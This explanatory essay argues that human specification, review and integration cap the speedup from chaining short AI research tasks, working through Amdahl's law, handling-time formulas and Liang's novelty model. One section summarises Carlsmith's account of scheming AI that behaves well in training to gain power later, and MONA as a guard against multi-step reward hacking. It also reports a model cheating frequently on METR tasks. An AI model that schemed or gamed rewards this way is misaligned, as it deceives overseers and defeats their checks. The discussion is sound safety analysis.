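# How human specification, review and integration limit the speedup from short AI research tasks

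## Why people would chain short AI tasks, and what work is left to them

Artificial intelligence researchers now hand much of their practical work to AI models, including writing code, starting experiments, watching training runs and analysing results. A model that uses tools to do such work, taking one action after another until it has a result, is called an agent. A person can give an agent a whole project, or cut the project into short pieces and assign them one at a time. In the second case, the person has to specify each piece, check the result and work out what it means for the rest of the project. Newer models finish the pieces faster but the person doesn't speed up, so human work takes a growing share of the total time, a pattern computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. How much of the speedup remains matters to AI safety because some researchers would keep the pieces short on purpose.

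### A project in two short tasks

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a change in training makes a language model give fewer false answers. The change adds a few thousand training examples in which the right reply to a question is "I don't know".

She first has to turn the question into an experiment. She chooses 1,000 factual questions with known answers and two copies of a small model, one trained with the extra examples and one without. Then she asks an AI for a script that trains both copies, asks them the questions and saves their replies. She specifies where the data are, how much computing time the script may use, and that the two copies must differ only in the added examples. The AI returns the script within minutes. She reads it and tries it on ten questions, looking mainly for mistakes that would spoil the comparison without stopping the program, such as test questions that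 also appear in the training data. After a correction or two, she runs the script overnight.

In the morning she writes a second request, for the analysis: sort every reply into correct, false or declined, count them, and estimate how far chance could explain the difference. She goes through a sample of the sorted replies to see whether she would have sorted them the same way. Say the counts come out like this:

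| | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added examples | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| With the added examples | 520 | 200 | 280 |

False answers are down by a third, but she still cannot write that the change works, because the model also declines much more often. If it had declined 180 more questions, picked at random from those it used to answer, false answers would have dropped to 240 and correct ones to 480. Declining more questions at random could therefore account for 60 of the 100 missing false answers. The other 40 suggest that the model is somewhat selective, declining more often where it would have been wrong. Whether the drop in false answers is worth losing 80 correct ones depends on what the project is for. She might order a third piece of work, try a different training change, or stop, and the AI's two outputs don't determine which she should do.

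A *short task* is a piece of work that an AI finishes and hands back before the next piece is assigned. This project has two, the script and the analysis. The researcher is the *integrator*. *Specification* is telling the AI what to do, including the context and the standard the result must meet, such as her rule that the two copies be alike. *Review* is checking an output before relying on it. *Integration* is fitting accepted results together and deciding what they imply for the next task, as she was doing when she noticed the declined answers. A short task's *handling time* is the human time it takes for all three. It doesn't include choosing the opening question, which the researcher does once per project.

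*Task length* means the time a skilled person would need for the task, say five and a half hours for the script and three and a half for the analysis, however quickly the AI finishes. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, defines it the same way. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also does not count solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them in an hour by working in parallel. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. If a task like that is cut into a chain of short ones, each step still depends on earlier steps, and the integrator has to carry the knowledge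 from one to the next.

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour to the one in the example. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of work inside the company, sorts the use of agents by six phases of AI research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In the example, the script falls under "build" and the second task under "analyse", while the integrator does the deciding and most of the design. At OpenAI, the agents' output grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of it. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

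### Two reasons for keeping tasks short

For years, people had to chain short AI tasks because models could not reliably complete long ones. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For o3, a leading model that spring, it was around 110 minutes, and the figure for the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A commentary on the paper, *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, gives two seconds for GPT-2, the earliest model in the series, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because a model fails half the time at its 50% horizon, anyone who wanted dependable output had to divide the work into even shorter tasks. A project of several days therefore needed human work at many points along the way.

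The other reason is safety, and it would remain however capable the models became. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines the possibility that an AI performs well in training to help itself, or other AIs, gain power later, which he calls *scheming*. A schemer is hard to tell from a model with good motives because it also behaves well on the tests that people design to reveal its motives. According to Carlsmith, a model must meet three conditions to scheme. It must understand that it is in training and what training rewards, have goals for what happens after the training episode, and believe that earning reward now will give it, or other AIs, more power to achieve them. His gut estimate of the probability of scheming was roughly 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better-than-human model that developers train by standard methods on varied, long-horizon tasks. He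 thought that training on shorter-horizon tasks might lower the risk.

Short training bears on the second prerequisite. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period after an action over which training pushes the model to care about consequences. Training penalises a goal that leads the model to give up reward within the episode for something beyond it, unless the model is already behaving well for strategic reasons. But this is as true of a month-long episode as of a five-minute one, as Carlsmith concedes in *Is scheming more likely in models trained to have long-term goals?* (2023), a section of the report that he also posted separately. The case for short episodes in particular is weaker. A model trained on month-long episodes practises reasoning about distant consequences and learns more about them, and a goal that reaches past the month could build on that. Carlsmith also has a hunch that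 a model under pressure to care about a whole year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future, though he says he cannot see how to justify it. The argument therefore supports the claim that short episodes make goals beyond the episode less likely, but nobody has measured by how much.

Carlsmith thinks systems with such short horizons would be useful for a good deal of safety research. His examples include writing research papers under human and AI supervision over fairly short periods, running short experiments, finding bugs in a codebase and attacking a system to test its security. He also argues that a person could use such a system to reach a distant goal without knowing how to get there alone. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, and has an AI that is driven only by the reward for the next step it suggests. If the person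 can recognise a good next step, though not invent one, then the AI's best way to earn its reward is to suggest good steps, and together these move the person towards the goal. This chain of short tasks depends heavily on the person's review of each step.

Carlsmith lists ways this could fail. Some necessary tasks may be too hard for people even to check. Developers may not be able to control a model's goals well enough to keep them short-term. Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. A separate question is whether a scaffold, the software around a model that splits work and passes notes between model calls, restores long-range planning. Finally, the method may not be competitive with training long-horizon systems directly. He calls all of these fair concerns. The last depends partly on speed, and handling time determines much of that speed.

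*MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", applies this idea to training. The model learns only from the immediate reward for each action. That reward reflects a judgement of whether the action serves the long-term aim, made without waiting for the real outcome. The method is meant to prevent multi-step cheating, in which an early action sets up an exploit that is rewarded later. Because the later reward does not count towards the early action, training does not reinforce the setup.

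Task length, the length of a training episode and how far ahead a model's goals reach are three different things. Carlsmith points out in *Two concepts of an "episode"* that a model rewarded in training for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could still learn to want as many coins as possible for all time. People can also give half-hour tasks to a model that trained on month-long ones. Short assignments alone only give people more chances to check the model's work, so a developer who also wants to limit how far ahead its goals reach has to shorten the training episodes too.

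### From necessity to choice

By late 2026 agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post of March 2026, reports that of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. In June METR (2026) tested a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated its 50% horizon at about 11 hours if the model's frequent cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement. OpenAI reported in September that, under human direction, its agents could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May a quarter of sampled individual users of Codex, its coding agent, had requested at least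 one task that would take a person more than eight hours. A model made those estimates from the transcripts, and they count requests whether or not the work succeeded.

AI agents often succeed at well-specified software tasks, but "often" is too strong for research tasks as they arise in practice. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) relays OpenAI's figure from November that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times what OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times Google's figure. Some of that gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and METR itself has warned that real work is messier. Agents' judgement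 also lags behind their coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

So people still have to step in on messy work. For well-specified work of up to about a day, they can now choose whether to split it into half-hour tasks. Splitting it adds specifying, checking and joining that one longer assignment would avoid.

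### Attention and the calendar

The burden of this human work looks very different depending on whether one measures output per hour of human attention or *elapsed time*, the calendar time from a project's start to its end, including waiting.

The false-answers project can again serve as an example, with invented but plausible times. Working alone, the researcher starts at nine on Monday, spends six hours settling the question and writing the script, lets the training run for 16 hours overnight, and spends four hours on Tuesday on the analysis and the decision. She finishes at one o'clock, after ten hours of attention over 28 hours. With the AI, she needs one hour each day, and the AI needs a quarter of an hour each time. The run starts at a quarter past ten on Monday and ends while she is asleep, so she begins the analysis at nine on Tuesday and has her answer at a quarter past ten. Her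 output per hour of attention has risen fivefold, but the project still takes a little over 25 hours instead of 28, a speedup of about 1.1.

She can spend the hours she saved on other projects. With enough computers, she could run five such experiments in parallel and have all the results by Tuesday afternoon, though none before Tuesday morning. If each experiment depends on the previous result, the five still take five nights.

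The right measure depends on whether attention or calendar time is scarcer. A small team with many independent questions is short of attention, so short tasks may serve it very well. Carlsmith expects the critical period for safety research to be worryingly short in calendar time. Under that kind of deadline, the fivefold figure matters little unless the questions can run in parallel.

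## Amdahl's law with a person as the serial part

The false-answers project gained little calendar time because the AI could not shorten the overnight training run, which took 16 of the original 28 hours. If everything else had taken no time, the project would still have lasted 16 hours, a speedup of 1.75. Amdahl's law generalizes that calculation. It also applies when the slow part is a person's work, but some of that work exists only because an AI is doing the rest, which complicates the calculation.

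### From Amdahl's computers to a formula

Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that sequential work limits how much faster extra processors can make a computer. He was responding to designers who held that the single processor had reached its limits, and that only many processors working together could go much faster. For about ten years, he noted, the "housekeeping" of managing data had made up a steady 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs. It seemed to be sequential, so extra processors would not help with it. A machine built for a single purpose might halve that share, but he thought it very unlikely that anyone could cut it to a third of its size. That would leave 13% to 20% of the work going no faster than before, so he put the limit at five to seven times the speed of a single processor. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing would be wasted unless sequential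 processing sped up by nearly as much.

His paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote the argument out as a formula. To derive it, let the original work take one unit of time. A fraction f of it, the *serial fraction*, goes no faster than before. The rest, 1 − f, runs s times as fast and so takes (1 − f)/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

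As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/f. This limit is the *ceiling*, the speedup if the accelerated part took no time. With a serial fraction of 0.2, the ceiling is 5. Making the rest ten times as fast gives a speedup of 3.6, and making it a hundred times as fast gives 4.8.

Gustafson wrote the formula down to dispute how people used it. It assumes that the job stays the same size. At Sandia National Laboratories, people with 1,024 processors ran larger simulations instead of running their old ones faster, and the serial part hardly grew. A researcher with a fast AI may likewise take on bigger projects. But Amdahl's version is the right one for working out how much sooner a given project ends, because the size of that job is fixed.

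The fraction f has to be a share of the original work, before anything got faster. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours of the day in meetings and four hours coding with an agent, at four times the unaided speed. The coding would have taken 16 hours without AI, so the meetings are 4 hours out of 20 and f is 0.2. The formula then gives a speedup of 2.5, which is also METR's answer. Setting f at 0.5, because meetings fill half of the day with AI, would wrongly give 1.6.

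### Work that delegation creates

The simplest way to apply the law to AI agents is to set f to the human share of a workflow. Mathews (2026) does this in *Amdahl's law for AI agents* and concludes that if people account for 40% of the time, no improvement in the agents can raise the speedup above 2.5. He adds that a half-hour review hardly matters when the agent takes two hours, but dominates when the agent takes 30 seconds.

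Unlike Amdahl's housekeeping, which was part of the job on any machine, much of an integrator's work is needed only because the task was delegated. If the researcher in the false-answers project wrote the analysis herself, she would not have to explain in writing which replies count as declined, or read someone else's code to find out whether it does what she meant. She would still check her own work, but she would know how she had done it.

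METR had to exclude this extra work when it estimated how long 5,305 sessions with a coding agent would have taken without AI. Its instructions assigned zero minutes to setting up agents, searching for earlier sessions and asking the agent to explain code it had just written, since nobody working without AI would need to do these things. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes similar chores in a mathematical project on AdaBoost, a well-known machine-learning algorithm. The researchers kept some conversations going, opened new ones to get critiques, and copied summaries by hand from one model to another. They got a correct result, but most of the human effort had moved from producing arguments to verifying them.

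Software developers report much the same. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of surveyed developers said agents reduced their workload, so the new work usually takes less effort than the work it replaces. But 59% said understanding and reviewing code they had not written was very or extremely demanding, and 58% said the same of tracking changes across files, sessions or agents.

When a person is the serial part, the arithmetic differs from Amdahl's in two ways. First, delegating a task can take longer than doing it oneself, whereas in Amdahl's formula speeding up part of a job can never slow the whole. Second, the human share of the work isn't fixed, because it depends on how many pieces someone cuts the project into.

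### A model of handling time

Let L be the length of a task in hours. Suppose that handling it takes c hours regardless of length, plus r hours for every hour of task length:

handling time = c + rL

The fixed part, c, covers what the integrator does once per task, such as explaining the project so far, opening the result, recalling where it fits and choosing what to assign next. The other part grows with the output, because a longer task has more requirements to spell out, more code to read and more figures to check against their sources.

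If the AI's own work takes no time, handling replaces L hours of human work, so

ceiling = L / (c + rL) = 1 / (r + c/L)

As tasks get longer, c/L shrinks and r stays where it is. The ceiling rises towards 1/r but never reaches it.

For illustration, let c be 0.2, or 12 minutes per task, and r be 0.15, or nine minutes for each hour of task length. Those values would give the researcher about an hour of handling for her script and three quarters of an hour for her analysis, roughly what the example assumed. Here is what they imply for eight hours of work, depending on how she cuts it up:

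| Length of each task | Number of tasks | Fixed handling | Handling that grows with output | Total handling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 16 | 3.2 hours | 1.2 hours | 4.4 hours | 1.8 |
| Two hours | 4 | 0.8 hours | 1.2 hours | 2.0 hours | 4.0 |
| Eight hours | 1 | 0.2 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.4 hours | 5.7 |

Short tasks take more human time because of c. Splitting the work into sixteen tasks instead of one adds three hours of fixed handling and nothing else. The 1.2 hours from r are the same in every row, and r is why very long tasks gain so little more. Even for a month-long task, the ceiling on the speedup stays below 6.7. The two parts are equal at a task length of c/r, here 80 minutes, and the fixed part is larger for shorter tasks.

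Other models keep only one of the two parts. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) makes human effort proportional to the size of the task, as if c were zero. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) comes close to setting r at zero. In its model, an AI can carry out several steps in a row while a person checks only the last output, so a longer chain needs no more checking per attempt but is more likely to fail.

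In one of their examples, AI has a 30% chance of succeeding at the second of three steps, and doing that step by hand would take less human time than using the AI. Giving all three steps to the AI still takes less than half as much human time as assigning each step separately to the person or the AI, whichever requires less human time for that step (15.6 units against 35.4). The person checks once, with a few retries, and no longer has to do the time-consuming first step by hand.

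Checking only the final result works if mistakes made along the way show up in it. In the false-answers project, they might not. If test questions had slipped into the training data, the final table would have looked normal, and perhaps better than it should. For this kind of research, some checking has to grow with the amount of work, so it is safer to keep r in the model.

### Failures, undelegated work and waiting

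The maximum speedup of 4 for two-hour tasks assumes that the AI always succeeds, that the whole project can be delegated to it and that its work takes no time. Each assumption makes the estimate too high.

Suppose first that only 80% of attempts succeed, and that each attempt takes the full half hour of handling. The integrator then needs an average of 1/0.8, or 1.25, attempts per task, which takes 37.5 minutes and lowers the ceiling on the speedup to 3.2. Demirer and colleagues treat failures the same way, dividing the human time for one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. This rule probably overstates the human time, because after a failure people usually improve the request, and they check the second version faster because they know the task better. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, acknowledges this about its own version of the calculation. On the other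 hand, the rule assumes that the integrator notices every failure.

Now suppose every attempt succeeds, but 10% of the project stays wholly human, perhaps choosing the question or agreeing with colleagues on what would count as an answer. Of each original hour, six minutes stay as they were, and the other 54 shrink to a quarter, or 13.5 minutes of handling. The total is 19.5 minutes, which puts the ceiling on the speedup at 3.1. Leaving a tenth of the work undelegated therefore lowers the ceiling slightly more than having a fifth of the attempts fail.

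If the integrator also has to wait for the AI, the AI's speed affects the speedup. An AI ten times as fast as a person would do the 54 minutes of delegated work in 5.4 minutes, which raises the total to 24.9 minutes and lowers the speedup to 2.4. The integrator can do something else while she waits, but that doesn't finish this project any sooner.

Ten times human speed is a reasonable guess for the AI, though measurements vary widely. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents needed 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed, making them about 8.5 times as fast. In *GDPval*, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts. At that speed, the overall speedup would rise from 2.4 to 3.0, and no faster model could raise it above 3.1.

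All of this fits into one formula. Let u be the share of the project that stays wholly human, p the probability that an attempt succeeds, and s the AI's speed relative to a person's:

time left per original hour = u + (1 − u) × (c/L + r + 1/s) / p

The speedup is one divided by this. With two-hour tasks and all three complications, each original hour of work still takes about 30 minutes, a speedup of 2.0. About six of those minutes are undelegated work, seven are fixed handling, ten are handling that grows with the output, and seven are waiting.

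The complications also narrow the gap between short and long tasks. With an AI that takes no time and never fails, the maximum speedup for eight-hour tasks is about three times that for half-hour ones. With the complications included, the speedups are 2.4 for eight-hour tasks and 1.2 for half-hour ones. This comparison still favors long tasks because it assumes an 80% success rate for both. In *GDPval*, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. If only 60% of attempts at eight-hour tasks succeeded, their speedup would drop to just under 2, slightly worse than two-hour tasks at 80%. The longest task a model can sometimes do is therefore not always the best choice for an integrator.

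### The break-even length

Below a certain length, handling a task takes longer than doing it. If the AI succeeds every time and takes no time itself, the break-even point is where L equals c + rL, so

break-even length = c / (1 − r)

With the illustrative values, the break-even point is 14 minutes. A 15-minute task is barely worth delegating, and a five-minute correction would take almost 13 minutes of handling. Failures and waiting raise the break-even point to c / (p − r − 1/s). With an AI ten times as fast as a person, it is 22 minutes at 80% success and 48 minutes at 50% success, so at the lower rate half-hour tasks would not be worth delegating. The undelegated share, u, does not affect the break-even point, since that work takes the same time either way.

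For a task of a given length, the same condition sets a minimum success rate, equal to the time the person spends on one attempt divided by the time the task would take by hand. This threshold is the same whether the person keeps retrying or gives up after one failure and does the task alone. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, an essay on delegating to AI, describes a one-hour task whose result takes thirty minutes to check, and advises delegating it only if success is very likely. If the person spent time only on checking, the threshold would be 50%. Another fifteen minutes for writing the request and waiting would raise it to 75%. For a ten-hour task, the same 45 minutes would give a threshold of 7.5%.

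*GDPval* contains a test of this threshold. Its experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review an AI's version, so delegating should save time only if the AI succeeds more than about 27% of the time. *GDPval* counts the AI as successful when a grader prefers its work to a human expert's, and assumes that otherwise the expert redoes the task from scratch. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time and gave a speedup of 0.87, which means that using it was slower than working without it. o4-mini succeeded 29.1% of the time and gave a speedup of 1.02. GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time and gave a speedup of 1.12, or 1.39 if the expert kept retrying the model.

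Those models are old now, and the standard was strict, because graders thought many of the losing GPT-5 outputs were good enough to use. One Useful Thing reports that the later GPT-5.2 tied with or beat the experts 72% of the time, and calculates that, allowing an hour to evaluate each result, it would save an average of three hours on a seven-hour task, a speedup of 1.75.

People who use agents every day also reach the break-even point. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked engineers where they had lost time when using coding agents. Of 67 substantive answers, 21% mentioned prompting, managing context and steering, and 18% mentioned verifying the output. One engineer wrote that at some point prompting and reviewing take more time than the agent saves. But the same engineers often used agents for unfamiliar code or technologies. If a task takes a specialist half an hour but would take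 someone else a day, that person can save time by delegating it even if the specialist would not, provided they can tell whether the result is right.

### Measuring the inputs

How much the answer depends on c and r changes with task length. This table shows the ceiling when one of them is half its illustrative value:

| Task length | Ceiling with c = 0.2 and r = 0.15 | With c halved | With r halved |
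|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Two hours | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Eight hours | 5.7 | 6.2 | 10.0 |

Someone who limits tasks to half an hour for safety would gain most from reducing c, for instance by using standard project descriptions that the integrator can reuse. Checking each hour of output faster helps far more with eight-hour tasks.

The best direct measurement of checking time comes from *GDPval*, whose software recorded how long experts took to grade an output. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses *GDPval*'s averages to calculate that having an AI do the tasks and an expert check the results is at most 3.7 times as fast as doing the tasks by hand, even if the AI answers instantly and is always right. OpenAI had announced that models could do the tasks about 100 times as fast as experts. Fortune's *OpenAI study suggests AI may be about to eclipse human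 expertise* (2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this figure left out human oversight, iteration and integration.

If all 109 minutes of review count towards r, it rises from 0.15 to 0.27, and the ceilings in the table's first column fall to 1.5, 2.7 and 3.4. But a single average cannot show how much of the review time was fixed. Measuring that would require timing the handling of tasks of many lengths and fitting a line, with c as the intercept and r as the slope. *GDPval* also leaves out specification, because the benchmark supplies complete instructions. When its researchers cut those instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. So an integrator who reduces c by writing less may also lower p.

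There may not be a single value of r. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that the time needed to evaluate a piece of AI-assisted research depends on how new it is, what evidence is available, how much the researcher knows and what the consequences of an error would be. The length of the output is a poor guide to that time, because a short proof can take days to check, while a long table may need only a few minutes if a program can recompute it.

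Careless checking can also make r look small. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page financial brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other only reads it, accepts it and finishes in six. Measured by time alone, the second analyst has a speedup of 15, but someone else will have to find the two errors. A measurement of handling time therefore needs an independent count of the mistakes left in the work.

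Records of agent sessions are easier to collect but less precise. METR counted a person as working with an agent during any ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. Windows that long are too coarse to measure a c of about 12 minutes, and the method misses long reviews during which nobody types anything. Task times are also harder to measure when people run several agents at once, a problem that METR's *February 2026 progress report* raises about its studies of developers.

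Task length is also uncertain. METR had a model estimate how long the work in the same sessions would have taken without AI, and on average its estimates were within a factor of two to three of people's own estimates. An error that large could hide most of the difference between the speedup ceilings for half-hour and two-hour tasks.

Success rates are easier to collect, because a company can use an AI classifier to label the outcomes of thousands of sessions, as OpenAI does. But a "success" can include extra handling partway through. Over six months of 2026, more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour research tasks involved at least one human intervention. The 46% that OpenAI reported in November for two-to-four-hour research tasks includes only work that agents finished unaided. If each remaining attempt required a full new round of handling, the ceiling for a three-hour task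 would fall from 4.6 to 2.1. If a short hint were enough to rescue most of those attempts, the ceiling would fall much less.

The undelegated share is easy to overestimate once people already use AI. In the two-hour example with all the complications, undelegated work that made up a tenth of the original time takes up a fifth of the total time with AI. Someone who took the 20% from a diary kept today and used it as u in the formula would get a speedup of 1.8 instead of 2.0. The error grows as the rest of the work gets faster. At the two-hour ceiling of 3.1, the same undelegated work takes up almost a third of the total time. To get u right, researchers need records from before they started delegating, or an estimate of how long the delegated work would have taken them.

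## Whether the human share stays constant as projects and models grow

A ceiling on the speedup calculated from handling time and undelegated work applies to one project and one model. The next project may be ten times as large, and the next model may need less explanation and make fewer mistakes. The ceiling rises if the human share of the work shrinks with these changes, but if the share stays the same, faster AI eventually stops helping.

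### Liang's model of novelty

Liang argues that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, however good the agent is. Liang models a task as a sequence of E small decisions, such as which data to leave out or how to label an ambiguous reply. The task's *novelty*, ν (nu), is the fraction of these decisions for which the agent cannot reliably guess what the person wants.

Human effort has four parts. Specification takes effort for each novel decision, so it comes to νE. Verification takes at least a fixed amount per decision, because the output grows with E and a person has to look at some of it. For correction, Liang pictures the agent's work as a random walk around the intended path. After E steps it has typically strayed by a distance proportional to √E, and keeping it within a set tolerance means stepping in at regular intervals, so the number of corrections also grows with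 E. The fourth part is decomposition, which means cutting the task into pieces that the agent can do. Liang gives it a constant cost per decision without deriving it. Altogether,

human effort = (ν + a + b + d) × E

where a, b and d are the effort per decision for verification, correction and decomposition. The sum in brackets does the same job as r in the handling-time model.

Liang states five assumptions and considers what would happen if each failed:

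| Assumption | If it fails, according to Liang |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent, and each needs a small, constant amount of instruction | One high-level instruction can settle many decisions, which may cut specification by a large factor |
| Each decision is either novel or routine, and a constant fraction is novel | An agent that guesses some decisions right 70% of the time needs less help, but effort still grows with E |
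| Checking requires a person to inspect the output | Automated tests or formal proofs could make checking effort constant |
| The person knows in advance what they want | In exploratory work people find out along the way, so they have to stay involved, which strengthens the argument |
| The agent does not learn during the task | Novelty could fall as the work proceeds, and specification might grow only with the logarithm of E |

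Liang concludes from these that human effort is either proportional to E or constant, with nothing in between. Better agents reduce the multiplier, but doubling the size of the task still doubles the human effort until the agent can do all of it alone.

The proportionality is an assumption. Liang acknowledges this and calls it bookkeeping, since four terms that each grow with E add up to a total that grows with E. The claim that human effort must be either proportional to E or zero also follows directly from treating the multipliers as constants, although Liang presents it as a real result. Effort could grow more slowly than the task only if a multiplier shrank as the task got longer, which the assumptions exclude. Liang also calls this claim the prediction most likely to be wrong.

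The paper's simulations don't test any of this. In the medium-novelty case, 30% of decisions are novel, and each of those takes one unit of human effort to specify. The agent gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right. Checking takes 0.05 units per decision, and correcting an error takes two. The formula therefore gives 0.30 units for specification, 0.05 for checking and 0.49 for correction, or 0.84 per decision, and the simulation produces the same total. A more capable agent, which gets 99% of routine decisions and 70% of novel ones right, catches 80% of its own errors and needs less checking, reduces human effort to 0.36 units per decision in both the formula and the simulation. These matches show that the program follows the formula. Testing whether real projects follow it would require records of human time on projects of very different sizes with the same agent.

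In the model, specification accounts for 0.30 of the 0.36 and depends only on novelty, so even an agent that never made a mistake and needed no checking would require 0.30. Liang sets the effort of working without an agent at 1, so the ceiling on the speedup is 1.2 with the ordinary agent, 2.8 with the better one and 3.3 with a perfect one. With 80% novelty and the ordinary agent, human effort is 1.99, about twice the effort of working alone. Once agents are fairly reliable, the speedup depends almost entirely on whether ν is really constant.

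### Instructions that settle many decisions

In the false-answers project, the researcher told the AI that the two copies of the model must differ only in the added examples. That one sentence fixed the second copy's learning rate, number of training steps, starting weights and every other setting, and it would have been enough whether there were twenty settings or two hundred.

Liang responds that people state their wishes at several levels of detail, and that these levels multiply as a task grows, so specification still grows at least as fast as E^(1−ε) for some small ε. The paper doesn't derive this bound. The bound also allows the human share to fall gradually as tasks grow, which the model excludes. If ε were 0.2, a task a thousand times as large could need only about 250 times as much instruction, which would reduce the human share by three quarters.

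A better answer is that people often don't know what they want until they see a result. Liang imagines giving an agent $10,000 and asking for an app that earns $100,000 a year. The request is short, but the person may later object to an app that is legally doubtful or that collapses after six months. Each objection adds a requirement that nobody could have written down at the start. The researcher had the same problem with declined answers. She had never said how many correct answers she would give up for fewer false ones, because she had no reason to consider it until the model declined 280 questions.

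The number of surprises like that in a larger project depends on how the project grows. If she repeats the same comparison on twenty models, the AI makes many more decisions, but she may face only a few new questions. If she follows each result with a different experiment, new questions keep arising at about the same rate. Liang's constant ν fits the second kind of project much better than the first.

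Learning during the task would also lower ν. If the chance that a decision is novel fell as one over the number of decisions already made, a person would specify only about 7 of the first 1,000 decisions, against 300 at a constant 30%. If it fell as one over the square root, she would specify about 62. Liang wrote in March 2026 that no system showed such a decline, because agents add to their working context during a task but do not update their weights. The context may be enough for many decisions. Once the researcher has explained which replies count as declined, a scaffold can pass that explanation to every later task. Checking would still grow with the output, so the total would stop being proportional to E only if checking also became rarer.

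Liang also doesn't expect ν to stay the same across model generations. Novel work becomes routine as agents and tools accumulate experience. If writing, calculus and programming are a guide, this happens smoothly over decades, but it may happen faster with agents. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites METR's estimate that the 50% time horizon has doubled every four to seven months. Longer horizons are not the same as lower novelty, because METR's tasks come with complete instructions. Still, a model that can do more of the work will probably also need fewer details spelled out.

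### How often someone has to check

Liang's other argument for a lasting human share concerns reliability. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes E steps without an error with probability p^E. At 99% per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. Someone who wants each stretch of work to be at least 80% reliable can therefore let the agent continue for log 0.8 / log p steps, rounded down, before checking:

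| Reliability per step | Steps between checks | Checks in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 5,000 |
| 95% | 4 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 22 | about 455 |
| 99.9% | 223 | about 45 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | about 4 |

For any one agent, twice as many steps need twice as many checks, as Liang says. But Liang also writes that checkpoint frequency falls "only logarithmically" as agents become more capable, which doesn't fit the formula. When errors are rare, the number of steps between checks is about 0.22 divided by the error rate. Each added nine of reliability cuts the error rate tenfold, so it also cuts the number of checks about tenfold. Liang adopts AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's premise that every nine takes about the same engineering effort. If so, checkpoint frequency falls exponentially with effort, much faster than logarithmically.

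People may keep a lasting share of the work because each further gain in AI accuracy costs more than the last. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model a firm that chooses how accurate to make an AI system. Accuracy improves with more data and computing power, but with sharply diminishing returns, so going from good to near-perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good. It is then often cheapest to stop early and leave the rest to people permanently. This is a sounder argument for a lasting human share than the checkpoint formula, though it weakens when many firms share one system. When Li and colleagues calibrated the model on computer vision, they found that sharing the development cost across the whole economy left people only a small part of the tasks worth automating.

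Making checks ten times rarer also doesn't necessarily reduce human work tenfold, because a check after 223 steps has more to cover than a check after four. If the integrator reads everything the agent has done since the last check, her total reading stays the same. She does the fixed part of each check less often, and she has fewer repairs to make. In 10,000 steps, she would find about 460 failed stretches at 95% per-step reliability, 90 at 99% and nine at 99.9%.

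Keeping tasks short for safety gives up part of this gain. If a person must check the work after every half-hour task, she does so whether the agent makes a mistake once in 20 steps or once in 1,000. A more reliable agent leaves her less to repair, but the fixed part of her handling time stays the same. Under such a rule, part of the human share stays constant as models improve.

### When more AI work can replace human work

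Amdahl's law and Liang's model both require a set amount of human work for each unit of AI work. In practice a researcher may be able to get the same progress from less thought of her own and more work by the AI. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by one percent. It is zero for left and right shoes, since an extra left shoe is useless alone, and very high for butter and margarine. With an elasticity σ, the standard formula for output is

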